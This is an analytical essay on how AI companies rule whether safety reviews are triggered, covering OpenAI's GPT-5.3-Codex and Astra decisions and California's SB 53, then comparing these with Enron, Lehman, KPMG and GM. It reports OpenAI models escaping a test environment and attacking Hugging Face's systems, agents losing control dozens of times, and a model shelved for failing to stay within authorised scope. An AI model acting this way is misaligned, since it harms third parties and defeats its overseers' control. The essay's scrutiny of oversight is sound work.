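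OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it checked their activity only afterwards. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not have been "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the critics' reading was right, OpenAI was using the model internally with protections it knew were insufficient under its own rule.

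### Two standards of proof in one document

Even under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards would have been required if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so the company also had to decide whether it did. It wrote that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this ability and "had to lean on proxy evaluations" such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on the proxy tests and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

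OpenAI treated hacking capability as present because it couldn't rule it out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had applied the stricter standard to autonomy too, it would have needed to rule it out with tests it considered inadequate, and it probably couldn't have done so.

OpenAI can fairly defend treating hacking more cautiously than autonomy. The model had passed three demanding hacking tests, which gave OpenAI a reason for caution, but there was no comparable result for autonomy. A company that assumed its models had every capability it couldn't measure would have to treat them all as dangerous. But OpenAI lacked a comparable result partly because it had no threshold for autonomy. As with the exemption for distilled models, the lack of a good test made it easier to conclude that nothing more was required.

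The system card also includes some contrary evidence from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". That falls short of the framework's definition, which requires a model to carry out something like a complete cyberattack without a human directing it, and CAISI's own experts were involved in the testing. Still, the finding makes a confident "no" harder to justify.

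Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the objections. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reported that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion.

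The Midas Project and Encode are not neutral critics, since both campaign for stricter rules and OpenAI had subpoenaed both during its litigation with Musk. But their argument depends on a published text that anyone can read, so their motives matter less than if they were reporting a private conversation.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. Its reply on the wording was weaker, because ambiguity alone doesn't favour the company. OpenAI stood to benefit from how the rule was interpreted, and it chose the interpretation itself, in the same document that announced the launch. It's also unclear who at OpenAI made that choice. The spokesperson said the SAG had confirmed a finding about the model's abilities, but didn't mention whether the group had ruled on what the sentence meant.

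### The same question after Hugging Face

Two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which revived the dispute. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models had "clearly" shown long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. In its statement, OpenAI promised a technical report but didn't answer him.

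The attack shows how quickly an exemption can become outdated, though not that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, a weaker model from five months earlier. OpenAI's reading made the safeguards depend on a capability that it couldn't measure well, so it might not notice when a later model acquired it. Even under that reading, the safeguards were required once a model had both capabilities, and reports that these models had worked independently for days suggest that at least one of them had both.

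### The missing risk tiers

By then OpenAI also had the Frontier Governance Framework, which California's SB 53 requires it to follow. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September.

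Forlini describes the framework as committing OpenAI to give each new model a tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the framework requires tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it has none for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI couldn't have assigned one there. It commits OpenAI to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but not specifically tier numbers. It also doesn't attach a particular safeguard to each tier. The complaint is therefore fairly weak as an accusation about missing numbers.

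A reader can also work out the answer for two of the categories. The framework's Tier 3 for cyber offence uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Tier 2 closely follows the High threshold. The tiers for biological and chemical weapons match OpenAI's thresholds in the same way. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it in effect put the model in Tier 3.

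Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, though it does track self-improvement, which is part of the same risk. The tiers for loss of control depend on factors such as whether a model can reliably escape detection or operate on its own for long periods. The qualifier about practicability applies to the use of tiers, but OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. That estimate should therefore exist for each covered model, and some details of it should be public.

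OpenAI did publish related evidence in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. It reported that the model respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those tests measure how a model tends to behave, but most of the loss-of-control tiers concern what it could do if it misbehaved. A model that behaves well may still be able to evade its monitors.

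OpenAI repeated to *Fortune* its position from May that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach. This accounts for the missing cyber tiers, but it doesn't help OpenAI on loss of control, because the older framework has no equivalent assessment. The Midas Project's best argument is that OpenAI owed the public a summary of the loss-of-control assessment. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on whether it made that assessment and whether its published alignment tests count as details of it. Readers of the system cards can judge only the second question.

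### What California has done

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. Its later action was prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. It announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

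In mid-November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape, missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Unfair competition law can cover misleading assurances to the public, so a company's promise may matter in court even if it isn't in the document SB 53 requires.

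These are allegations in a case only weeks old, and they mainly concern testing inside the company. A court could decide the case without ruling on what "in conjunction with" meant or whether GPT-6 Astra needed a risk tier.

### Rulings that went against the company's interest

Companies have also made trigger decisions that placed extra burdens on themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which meant filters against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model met the threshold for these protections, which was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. But it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model.

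Anthropic's policy at the time helped to produce this result by requiring the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Doubt therefore led to more protection, whereas in OpenAI's ruling on autonomy it led to less. However, about a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against some sophisticated insiders, which made the stricter rules easier to meet shortly before the company accepted that they applied.

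Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has since written that the old policy produced "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His admission is more persuasive than his reassurance because he is an insider and the admission is against the company's interest.

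OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra is the most disruptive example. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026, when the rating was still only a possibility, the company paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. The wording would have allowed OpenAI to wait for the further tests that led to the final rating on September 1 before slowing anything down.

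OpenAI was under investigation by then, and a "Critical" rating could also advertise how capable a model is. The rating didn't prevent a release, and GPT-6 Astra came out in early September with limits on access. This makes the ruling less admirable, but the pause and the monitoring were still a burden on the company.

Several experts told Nolan in July that at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face already seemed to be Critical. Johnston agreed, but he conceded that the definition left room for argument, because it requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't say at the time whether the models met the threshold. It has since called Astra the first model it had placed at that level, which implies that it had not placed the earlier ones there. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had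 deactivated the unreleased model among them.

Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model fell short "in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for staying within scope, so OpenAI's staff applied a standard beyond the written triggers. But the case is weak evidence about trigger rulings, because nobody could plausibly have argued that a new flagship model was exempt. A cheap, slightly modified model like Heron Lite would be a harder test.

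### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The disputed reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team affects the people who gather the evidence for these rulings. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public. Constantin repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial the next day and noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story.

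The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, such as biology and cybersecurity, and apparently nobody lost a job. They disagree about whether there is still a team. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists a head of preparedness and a head of safety systems as separate posts, while OpenAI named only Saachi Jain in its reply, to whom all the specialists report.

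The reported reorganisation doesn't show that OpenAI reviews fewer models. The SAG and the leadership make the formal rulings, and the change came before both the Critical rating of Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The reorganisation could matter more for a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where the answer depended on two capabilities combined. A cybersecurity specialist might see no reason to ask about autonomy, and OpenAI named no research lead for that area.

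### Why a quiet exemption would not appear here

A published system card is good evidence of the reasons a company is willing to defend. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex with the framework, see that the company had used different standards of proof for hacking and autonomy, and learn that its monitoring would not have been adequate. They couldn't learn who first proposed the narrower reading, whether anyone at the company objected, or whether the launch date influenced the decision.

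Critics also knew about the problem only because OpenAI had disclosed it. Without the note, they might still have noticed that the misalignment safeguards were missing, but they would have had much less evidence. OpenAI appears often among these disputes partly because it publishes detailed rules and system cards. Critics would find fewer contradictions at a company with vaguer rules, so the number of disputes is a poor measure of how often each company exempts its models.

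The favourable cases are selectively reported too. Anthropic and OpenAI had every reason to announce that they had been cautious, but companies do not announce that a product manager decided an update was too small to review. If a company exempted a model that only its own engineers use, a watchdog would have no launch, benchmark score or missing system card to notice.

Even a state with legal powers has had trouble getting more information. The attorney general says in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public first heard of the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack after it had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI has never publicly named the model.

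## Lawyers' opinions that kept scrutiny away: Enron, Lehman and KPMG

Outsiders rarely learn how an AI company decided whether a safety review was triggered, because they can't read its internal messages. But bankruptcy examiners obtained emails, memos and legal advice from the energy company Enron and the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and a Senate subcommittee obtained internal papers from the accounting firm KPMG. At all three companies, people used professional advice to avoid scrutiny by an auditor, a board, investors or a tax authority.

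### How an opinion letter works

An opinion letter is a lawyer's formal written statement of how the law applies to a transaction. Often someone other than the lawyer's client needs it. Suppose a bank transfers $100 million of loans to another company for cash and wants to record a sale. If the bank went bankrupt, a court might decide that the cash was a loan to the bank, secured by the transferred loans. The bank's auditor therefore asks for a "true sale" opinion before accepting the accounts.

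The lawyer assumes some facts, for example that the signatures are genuine, the documents contain the whole agreement, and the client has described the deal accurately. The lawyer then answers a narrow question, such as whether a court would treat this transfer as a sale, and usually limits the answer to one country's law and to certain readers.

The London law firm Linklaters (2006) wrote one of these letters for Lehman. The firm distinguished a sale from a charge, in which the seller keeps an interest in the asset and the buyer holds it only as security. It wrote that in a sale the seller "intends to transfer outright to the buyer his entire proprietary interest". A client's intent is partly a question of fact, and the lawyer mostly has to take the client's word for it.

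This is a sensible division of labour, since a law firm can't audit every deal it advises on. But people who rely on the letter tend to remember the conclusion and forget the assumptions. If the client has a side agreement that the lawyer doesn't know about, the opinion may correctly assess a transaction that differs from the real one.

### Enron's asset sales

Enron was one of the largest companies in the United States until it went bankrupt in December 2001. The bankruptcy court authorised an examiner to investigate the special purpose entities, separate companies that Enron had used to improve its accounts. *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003) describes a typical deal. Enron "sold" an asset to an entity that had borrowed 97 percent of the price. An Enron subsidiary promised to repay the loan with interest, and Enron guaranteed that promise. For a $100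 million asset, Enron could therefore record $100 million from a sale while remaining responsible for a $97 million debt. By the end of September 2001, these deals accounted for $2.1 billion of debt.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, required legal opinions before it would accept this treatment. Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, wrote some of them. Batson found evidence that the firm knew its opinions did not address the critical issues under the accounting standard FAS 140 and that Andersen was relying on them anyway. In another deal, a true-sale opinion allowed Enron to book a $20 million gain. According to Batson, Vinson & Elkins knew that the relevant part of the deal had no valid business purpose and that a true-sale opinion required one.

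A second firm, Andrews & Kurth, gave at least 24 opinions on such deals. Enron later repaid the loans early in 15 of the 28 deals the firm had worked on, undoing those deals and raising the question of whether Enron had ever really given up the assets. In December 1999 the firm asked Enron whether it mattered if Enron already planned to repay early when it made the deal. Batson found no evidence that Enron answered. In 2001 the firm revised an Enron memo which explained that early repayment was always the plan, but that this was not mentioned in the deal documents and "cannot be for financial accounting and legal opinion purposes". The memo gave the firm strong reason to doubt that the documents contained the whole deal.

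Batson's standard of proof was low. He asked whether there was enough evidence for a court to put a claim before a jury, even if other evidence pointed the other way. ABA Journal's *The National Pulse* reported that John Villa, Vinson & Elkins' lawyer, stressed that Batson had only identified possible claims and had not concluded that anyone committed malpractice.

### How Enron's own lawyers avoided a board vote

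The opinion letters affected how Enron reported its deals. Its in-house lawyers also ruled on whether the board of directors had to approve a transaction, which is much closer to deciding whether a review is triggered.

Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. LJM2 invested in four entities called the Raptors, which were supposed to protect Enron from losses on its investments. But the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, so they became less able to cover those losses as the share price fell. In early 2001 Enron rescued them with another 12 million shares, worth more than $600 million.

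Batson concluded that Enron's lawyers had searched for a way to do this without asking the board. They found an old resolution that let managers carry out "equity derivative" transactions involving up to 50 million Enron shares at a time. One lawyer, Joel Ephross, wrote that it was "exactly what we are looking for, except that the capacity looks short". The lawyers decided that the resolution covered the rescue, and the directors did not vote on the rescue. The wording may well have supported the lawyers, but the directors had presumably not intended it to cover a $600 million rescue of entities in which their chief financial officer had an interest.

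A numerical threshold didn't guarantee a board review either. From May 2000, Enron's policy required the board to approve the disposal of investments worth $500 million or more. One of the asset sales, Cerberus, was worth about $517 million, but nobody took it to the board. Batson could not determine why, though he noted that the deals might not have counted as disposals under the policy.

Enron's lawyers also used the words "where practicable", in the rule on disclosing an executive's interest in company transactions, to justify leaving out the amount of Fastow's interest. In January 2001 Jordan Mintz, general counsel of Enron's finance division, wrote that settling this wording was the "number one item" on the list. Fastow believed that Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, would shut LJM down if he knew how much Fastow had earned from one deal. Mintz thought Fastow might be right and wrote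 that the lawyers needed to be "creative". Vinson & Elkins advised on the omission without knowing the amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later sued Mintz and another in-house lawyer, Rex Rogers, over Enron's disclosures, and both settled.

### The inquiry into Sherron Watkins's warning

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, warned the company's chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the Raptors' accounting and Fastow's conflict of interest. She suggested hiring independent lawyers and auditors, and advised against using Vinson & Elkins because it had written true-sale opinions on some of the deals.

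James Derrick, Enron's general counsel, chose Vinson & Elkins anyway. He had practised there for 20 years. Enron paid the firm $36.4 million in 2001 and was reportedly its biggest client.

The firm reported to Derrick on October 15 in a letter, which *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reproduces in full. The letter begins with limits the firm had discussed with Derrick beforehand. The lawyers would not second-guess Andersen's accounting advice or analyse each transaction in detail. They interviewed nine Enron employees, including Watkins and Fastow, and two Andersen partners, but no former employees and nobody who had invested in LJM. Their task was to decide whether Watkins had raised "new factual information" that would justify a broader investigation.

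The word "new" meant that a fact Enron's managers and Andersen already knew was not a reason to investigate further, however serious it was. Watkins's main complaint was that the accounting was wrong, and she had based much of it on things the company already knew. The lawyers could therefore accept most of her facts and still conclude that no further investigation was needed.

Andersen identified two of Watkins's allegations that would change its view if true. One was that Fastow had an unwritten agreement with Skilling that LJM would never lose money in its dealings with Enron. The lawyers asked Fastow, who had the most reason to deny it, and he "adamantly" did. Watkins admitted that she had heard it only as a rumour. The lawyers noted that the allegation had no solid basis and expected Andersen to ask for assurances. In 2006, Fastow testified against Skilling and Lay that he had received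 such promises, though the lawyers had no way to know that in 2001.

The letter acknowledged that the accounting was "creative and aggressive" and warned of bad publicity and lawsuits, but concluded that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors. The next day, Enron announced $1.01 billion in charges and disclosed a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. It filed for bankruptcy seven weeks later.

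A special committee of Enron's board then investigated with lawyers and accountants who had not worked on the deals. In *Report of the Special Investigation*, its chairman, Powers (2002), wrote that the scope and process of the earlier review had "largely predetermined" its result. The committee had found the worst problems in the Raptors only by examining the transactions in detail and consulting accountants. Enron had ruled out both steps, and Vinson & Elkins had agreed to omit them. The committee also said the firm should have been more objective and critical about Enron's disclosures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins’ Turn in the Enron Spotlight*.

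Derrick and Vinson & Elkins defended themselves under oath before Congress, as recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002). Derrick said that a firm unfamiliar with the deals would have needed a long time to understand them, and that hiring another accounting firm to examine the allegations before any preliminary inquiry would have seemed extraordinary. Joseph Dilg, the law firm's managing partner, denied any conflict of interest because "we were not being asked to review our own work". He pointed out that the firm had warned Enron about several problems and that senior managers were already dealing with them. Fastow had sold his interest in LJM, and Enron had closed the Raptors before the firm delivered its written report. Graczyk's *Outside law firm probed complaints* reports that another partner, Max Hendrick, told the jury at Lay and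 Skilling's trial that office gossip and footnotes in Enron's accounts had fuelled many of Watkins's concerns.

Derrick's point about time has merit. The independent team started in October and reported on February 1, so a similar team starting in late August might have finished around the time Enron went bankrupt. A proper inquiry would probably not have saved the company. That is a reason for a quick first look, but not for giving the job to a firm that had worked on the deals. Dilg's defence depends on the limits of the assignment, which Vinson & Elkins had helped to set. Batson also found evidence that the firm had not fully disclosed its role in the deals, or that it had earlier shared some of Watkins's concerns.

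No court decided whether the firm had done wrong. In 2002, a federal judge allowed investors' claims against it to proceed. The firm settled with Enron's bankruptcy estate for $30 million in 2006, and the investors dropped their claims the next year. By then, Congress had told the SEC to require lawyers for public companies to report evidence of serious violations to more senior people.

### Lehman's Repo 105

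Lehman used the same accounting standard as Enron, FAS 140, to make itself look less indebted. Investment banks borrow heavily through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which the bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan, so the bank normally keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records the obligation to repay as a debt.

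In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 percent of the cash it received, compared with about 102 percent in an ordinary repo. It argued that because of this larger margin it no longer controlled the securities under FAS 140 and could record a sale. It used the cash to pay other debts just before the end of a quarter, published its accounts, and then borrowed again to buy the securities back. A bank with $350 billion of assets and $25 billion of its own capital has a leverage ratio of 14. If it moves $50 billion off the balance sheet in this way, the ratio falls to 12, although all the assets and debts return within days.

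The accounting also required a legal opinion that the transfer was a true sale. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would give one, according to ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, so it relied on the letter from Linklaters, which concerned the bank's European operations. English courts give more weight than American courts do to the form of the contract, under which the buyer becomes the owner. The practice dated from 2001, and a commentary on it in the Jamaica Gleaner (2010) noted that Linklaters limited its opinion to English law. Lehman's American businesses therefore sent securities to its London subsidiary, which carried out the repos for them.

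Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008. Its court-appointed examiner calculated how much the practice had changed the net leverage ratio that Lehman reported to investors (Valukas, 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*).

| End of quarter | Moved off the balance sheet | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
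| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Investors were watching this ratio closely in 2008, and Lehman was telling them it was bringing the ratio down. Institutional Investor's article *Anton Valukas* quotes the examiner's conclusion that Lehman used the transactions to report "significantly lower net leverage numbers than reality". Valukas, the examiner, found "colorable" claims, meaning claims plausible enough to bring to court, against Lehman's former chief executive, three former chief financial officers and its auditor, Ernst & Young. His main objection was that Lehman had not told investors about the practice, an objection that holds even if the accounting was technically correct.

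Linklaters replied, correctly, that Valukas had not criticised its opinions or suggested they were wrong. ABA Journal also reported no suggestion that the firm had broken British law. Linklaters had answered a question about English law and stated the limits of its answer. Ernst & Young maintained that the accounting was proper. New York's attorney general sued Ernst & Young in 2010 and settled for $10 million in 2015. The SEC brought no case against Lehman's executives over Repo 105.

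The Linklaters letter may have been right, which makes this case more troubling than Enron's. Lehman could route the transactions through whichever country's law supported the opinion it needed. Investors saw only a lower leverage ratio and didn't learn that the American lawyers had refused to give that opinion.

### KPMG's arithmetic for not registering

People at Enron and Lehman looked for a reading of the rules that would allow what they wanted to do, whereas a KPMG partner assumed that the rule applied and worked out what it would cost to break it.

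In the late 1990s KPMG sold tax shelters to very rich people. One, called OPIS, used a series of investments to create paper losses that clients could set against real gains. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, clients paid fees and other costs of 5 to 7 percent of the income they wanted to shelter. American law required the promoter of a tax shelter to register it with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Registration worked as a trigger for review because clients then had to put the registration number on their tax returns, where the IRS could use it to identify which returns to examine.

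On May 26, 1998, Gregg Ritchie, who led a KPMG group that developed shelters, sent a memo to Jeffrey Stein, a senior figure in the firm's tax practice. Frontline's *KPMG exhibits* reproduces it. Ritchie assumed for the purposes of the memo that OPIS met the legal definition of a tax shelter, but still recommended "the business/strategic decision not to register". His figures also appear in *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

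Ritchie estimated that the penalties would be no more than $14,000 for every $100,000 in fees, and proportionately less on larger deals. An average deal would earn KPMG $360,000 and expose it to a penalty of at most $31,000, so KPMG would keep about 91 percent of its fees even if the IRS caught every deal.

Ritchie also worried that KPMG would lose business to competitors who didn't register. On his figures, if registering drove away one client in eleven, it would cost KPMG more than paying the penalty on every deal. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected penalty on an average deal would fall to $3,100, less than 1 percent of the fee.

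KPMG did not register OPIS, which eventually brought in $28 million. At Ritchie's maximum rate, the penalty would have been about $3.9 million. At the Senate hearings, Carl Levin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that a different fine, $1,000 for promoting an abusive shelter, was like a parking ticket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*.

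KPMG (2003) told the subcommittee that the shelters dated from "an earlier time" at the firm and a very different regulatory environment, and that it no longer offered them. Ritchie could also have said in 1998 that the IRS was doing little to enforce the registration rule. These points help explain the decision not to register, but they don't justify it legally.

In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million in return for a deferred prosecution, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations*. The total included $100 million in civil fines for failing to register shelters and $128 million representing fees KPMG had earned. The fines came to about 78 cents per dollar of those fees, more than five times Ritchie's maximum of 14 cents. The comparison is rough, because the settlement covered several shelters and KPMG was negotiating to avoid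 a criminal trial. But Ritchie had counted only the penalties in the registration rules, and prosecutors alleged that KPMG's leaders had also been warned that going ahead and failing to register could lead to a criminal investigation.

Individuals mostly escaped punishment. A judge dismissed the charges against Stein and twelve other former KPMG employees because prosecutors had pressured the firm to stop paying the defendants' legal fees. He did not decide whether they were guilty.

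Clearer wording would not have helped here, because Ritchie had already assumed the answer that was worst for KPMG. An AI company could make the same calculation under California's SB 53, which sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. But like KPMG, it could leave out the largest costs, since the attorney general's case against OpenAI also relies on other laws.

### What the cases have in common

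The two Enron examples and Lehman's share four features, and an AI company's trigger ruling could have any of them.

| | Enron's asset sales | The Watkins inquiry | Lehman's Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question framed by the client | Is this transfer valid as a sale? | Did Watkins raise new facts? | Is this a sale in English law? |
| Facts taken as given | The documents contain the whole deal | Andersen's accounting is sound | The seller intends an outright transfer |
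| Choice among advisers | Enron kept returning to the same firms | Enron chose the firm Watkins had advised against | Lehman went to London after American firms declined |
| Reliance beyond the opinion's scope | Andersen accepted opinions that missed the critical accounting issues | A limited review became a reason not to hold a full one | An opinion for European operations supported the whole group's accounts |

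Framing the question probably does the most harm, because it can lead even an honest, careful adviser to give a useless answer. Suppose the product team asks a lawyer whether Heron Lite, a faster, cheaper version of Heron, counts as a new model. The lawyer may correctly say no. If the team had asked whether Heron Lite might have crossed a threshold that Heron had not, the lawyer would have had to send them to the people who run the tests.

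Taking facts as given is harder to avoid, because lawyers can't measure a model's ability to hack, just as Vinson & Elkins couldn't redo Andersen's audit. But Vinson & Elkins relied on Andersen's judgement while Andersen relied on lawyers' opinions, so each could assume the other had checked. At an AI company, the safety team may likewise assume that the lawyers have checked whether a model is covered, while the lawyers assume that the safety team would have objected if the model were dangerous.

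A company that can choose among lawyers has less need to mislead any of them, because it can keep asking until one agrees. Economists call this opinion shopping. That lawyer's opinion then looks like independent support for the company's view, especially if nobody mentions the earlier refusals.

KPMG fits this pattern only in part. Its tax shelters came with opinion letters that relied on clients' statements about their own investments, and prosecutors alleged that KPMG's leaders had been warned that these statements weren't credible. But KPMG's decision not to register the shelters didn't depend on any opinion.

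### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

These cases came to light because two companies collapsed and a Senate subcommittee investigated a third. They show how professional advice can keep scrutiny away, but not how often it does, and most opinion letters presumably cause no trouble. Fastow and several other Enron executives also committed crimes, whereas someone who exempts a model from a safety review may only be in a hurry, or may be correct that the model doesn't need one.

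Outside bodies set FAS 140 and the duty to register tax shelters, so Enron, Lehman and KPMG could interpret or break those rules but couldn't rewrite them. An AI company, however, can rewrite much of its own safety framework, so it has less need for a strained legal opinion.

Enron's and Lehman's auditors insisted on seeing a legal opinion before accepting the accounts, but no one outside an AI company normally requires a lawyer's letter before accepting that a model is exempt from safety review. This removes one way to misuse an opinion, but the lawyer may never have to write down the facts, the question or the limits of the answer. The closest parallels are therefore the internal decisions, such as the ruling at Enron that the Raptor rescue needed no board vote.

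The comparison is weakest for GPT-4 Turbo, even though an executive is said to have cited lawyers in that case. At Enron and Lehman, lawyers gave the opinions, and the dispute was about their scope and use. If Mira Murati's testimony is right, OpenAI's legal department never gave the ruling that Sam Altman attributed to it, so there was no opinion to check for a narrow question or a false assumption. Stricter standards for legal opinions would not have prevented this, but a rule that an exemption doesn't count until the lawyer has signed it might have.

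## Safety problems classified below the level of review: General Motors, Boeing, San Onofre and virus research

People who classify an engineering problem usually have less at stake than Enron's lawyers, who knew which answer their client wanted. These people may not realise that they are making a ruling. An engineer ticks a box on a form, or a programme officer sees nothing alarming in a grant proposal, and that determines which colleagues handle the matter. At General Motors (GM), Boeing, a Californian nuclear plant and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), early classifications like these helped to decide whether specialists would look for a danger.

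All four cases are public because people died, a power station closed or a research grant became notorious. Like the Enron and Lehman cases, they can show how a ruling goes wrong but not how often that happens, and hindsight makes every warning look clearer than it was. Only the nuclear case has a rough count of all the rulings made under the same rule.

### The "customer convenience" switch at General Motors

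In the early 2000s GM began selling small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A bump from the driver's knee or the weight of a key ring could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine, power steering and airbags then cut out, so a driver who lost control and crashed had no airbag protection.

GM engineers knew about the stalls by 2004, when a Cobalt stalled on the company's own test track after the driver's knee grazed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM did not recall the cars until 2014. It then hired a lawyer to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and searched over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

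The first internal report on the Cobalt's stalls classified them as a non-safety issue. According to the inquiry's findings, quoted by the consumer group Center for Auto Safety (2014), people at GM generally "did not regard moving stalls as an inherent safety problem". They reasoned that a driver could still steer to the side of the road. A car that loses power on a quiet street does usually roll to a stop, but other manufacturers' experience should have made them doubt this reasoning. The group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* counted more than 300 safety recalls for stalling.

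The engineers' worse mistake was to overlook the airbags. According to a passage quoted by GM Authority (2014), a news site about the company, they "completely failed to understand" that a driver whose switch had moved would lose airbag protection, so they saw the fault as a "customer convenience" problem, annoying but not dangerous.

*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a committee that drew engineers from different vehicle systems so that they would recognise when a problem in one system affected another. But the ignition switch problem was presented to GM's committees as an annoyance that needed a fix, so members could discuss a new key or a stiffer switch without anyone asking what else lost power when the existing switch moved.

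The label also made cost seem a legitimate reason to wait. In March 2005 engineers closed the first inquiry without a repair because none of the possible solutions was an "acceptable business case". DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* records that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, later stressed that the investigators had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost. Both can be true, because people who believe a defect is only an inconvenience can weigh it against the price of a better part without thinking they are compromising safety.

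One engineer lengthened the delay by approving a stronger switch in 2006 without changing its part number. Investigators later couldn't understand why newer Cobalts had fewer airbag failures than older ones, because both switches had the same part number.

### What GM's lawyers knew

GM's in-house lawyers had information that many of the engineers lacked, because lawsuits by crash victims and their families brought in police reports and expert witnesses. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper who had studied a fatal crash wrote that the switch had apparently slipped out of "run" and that the airbags hadn't opened. GM had a copy in its files that year, but nobody acted on it.

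From 2010, outside lawyers warned General Motors' in-house lawyers that juries might award punitive damages over the airbags. In 2011 the in-house lawyers asked for an engineering investigation, which went on for more than two years while they kept settling claims. Asking the engineers was sensible, but the lawyers didn't insist on an answer, and each group could regard the matter as the other's responsibility.

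GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, said he first learned of the defect in February 2014. One reason was that GM's rules required his lawyers to get his approval only for settlements above $5 million. The Cobalt claims settled for less, except one that reportedly settled for exactly that amount.

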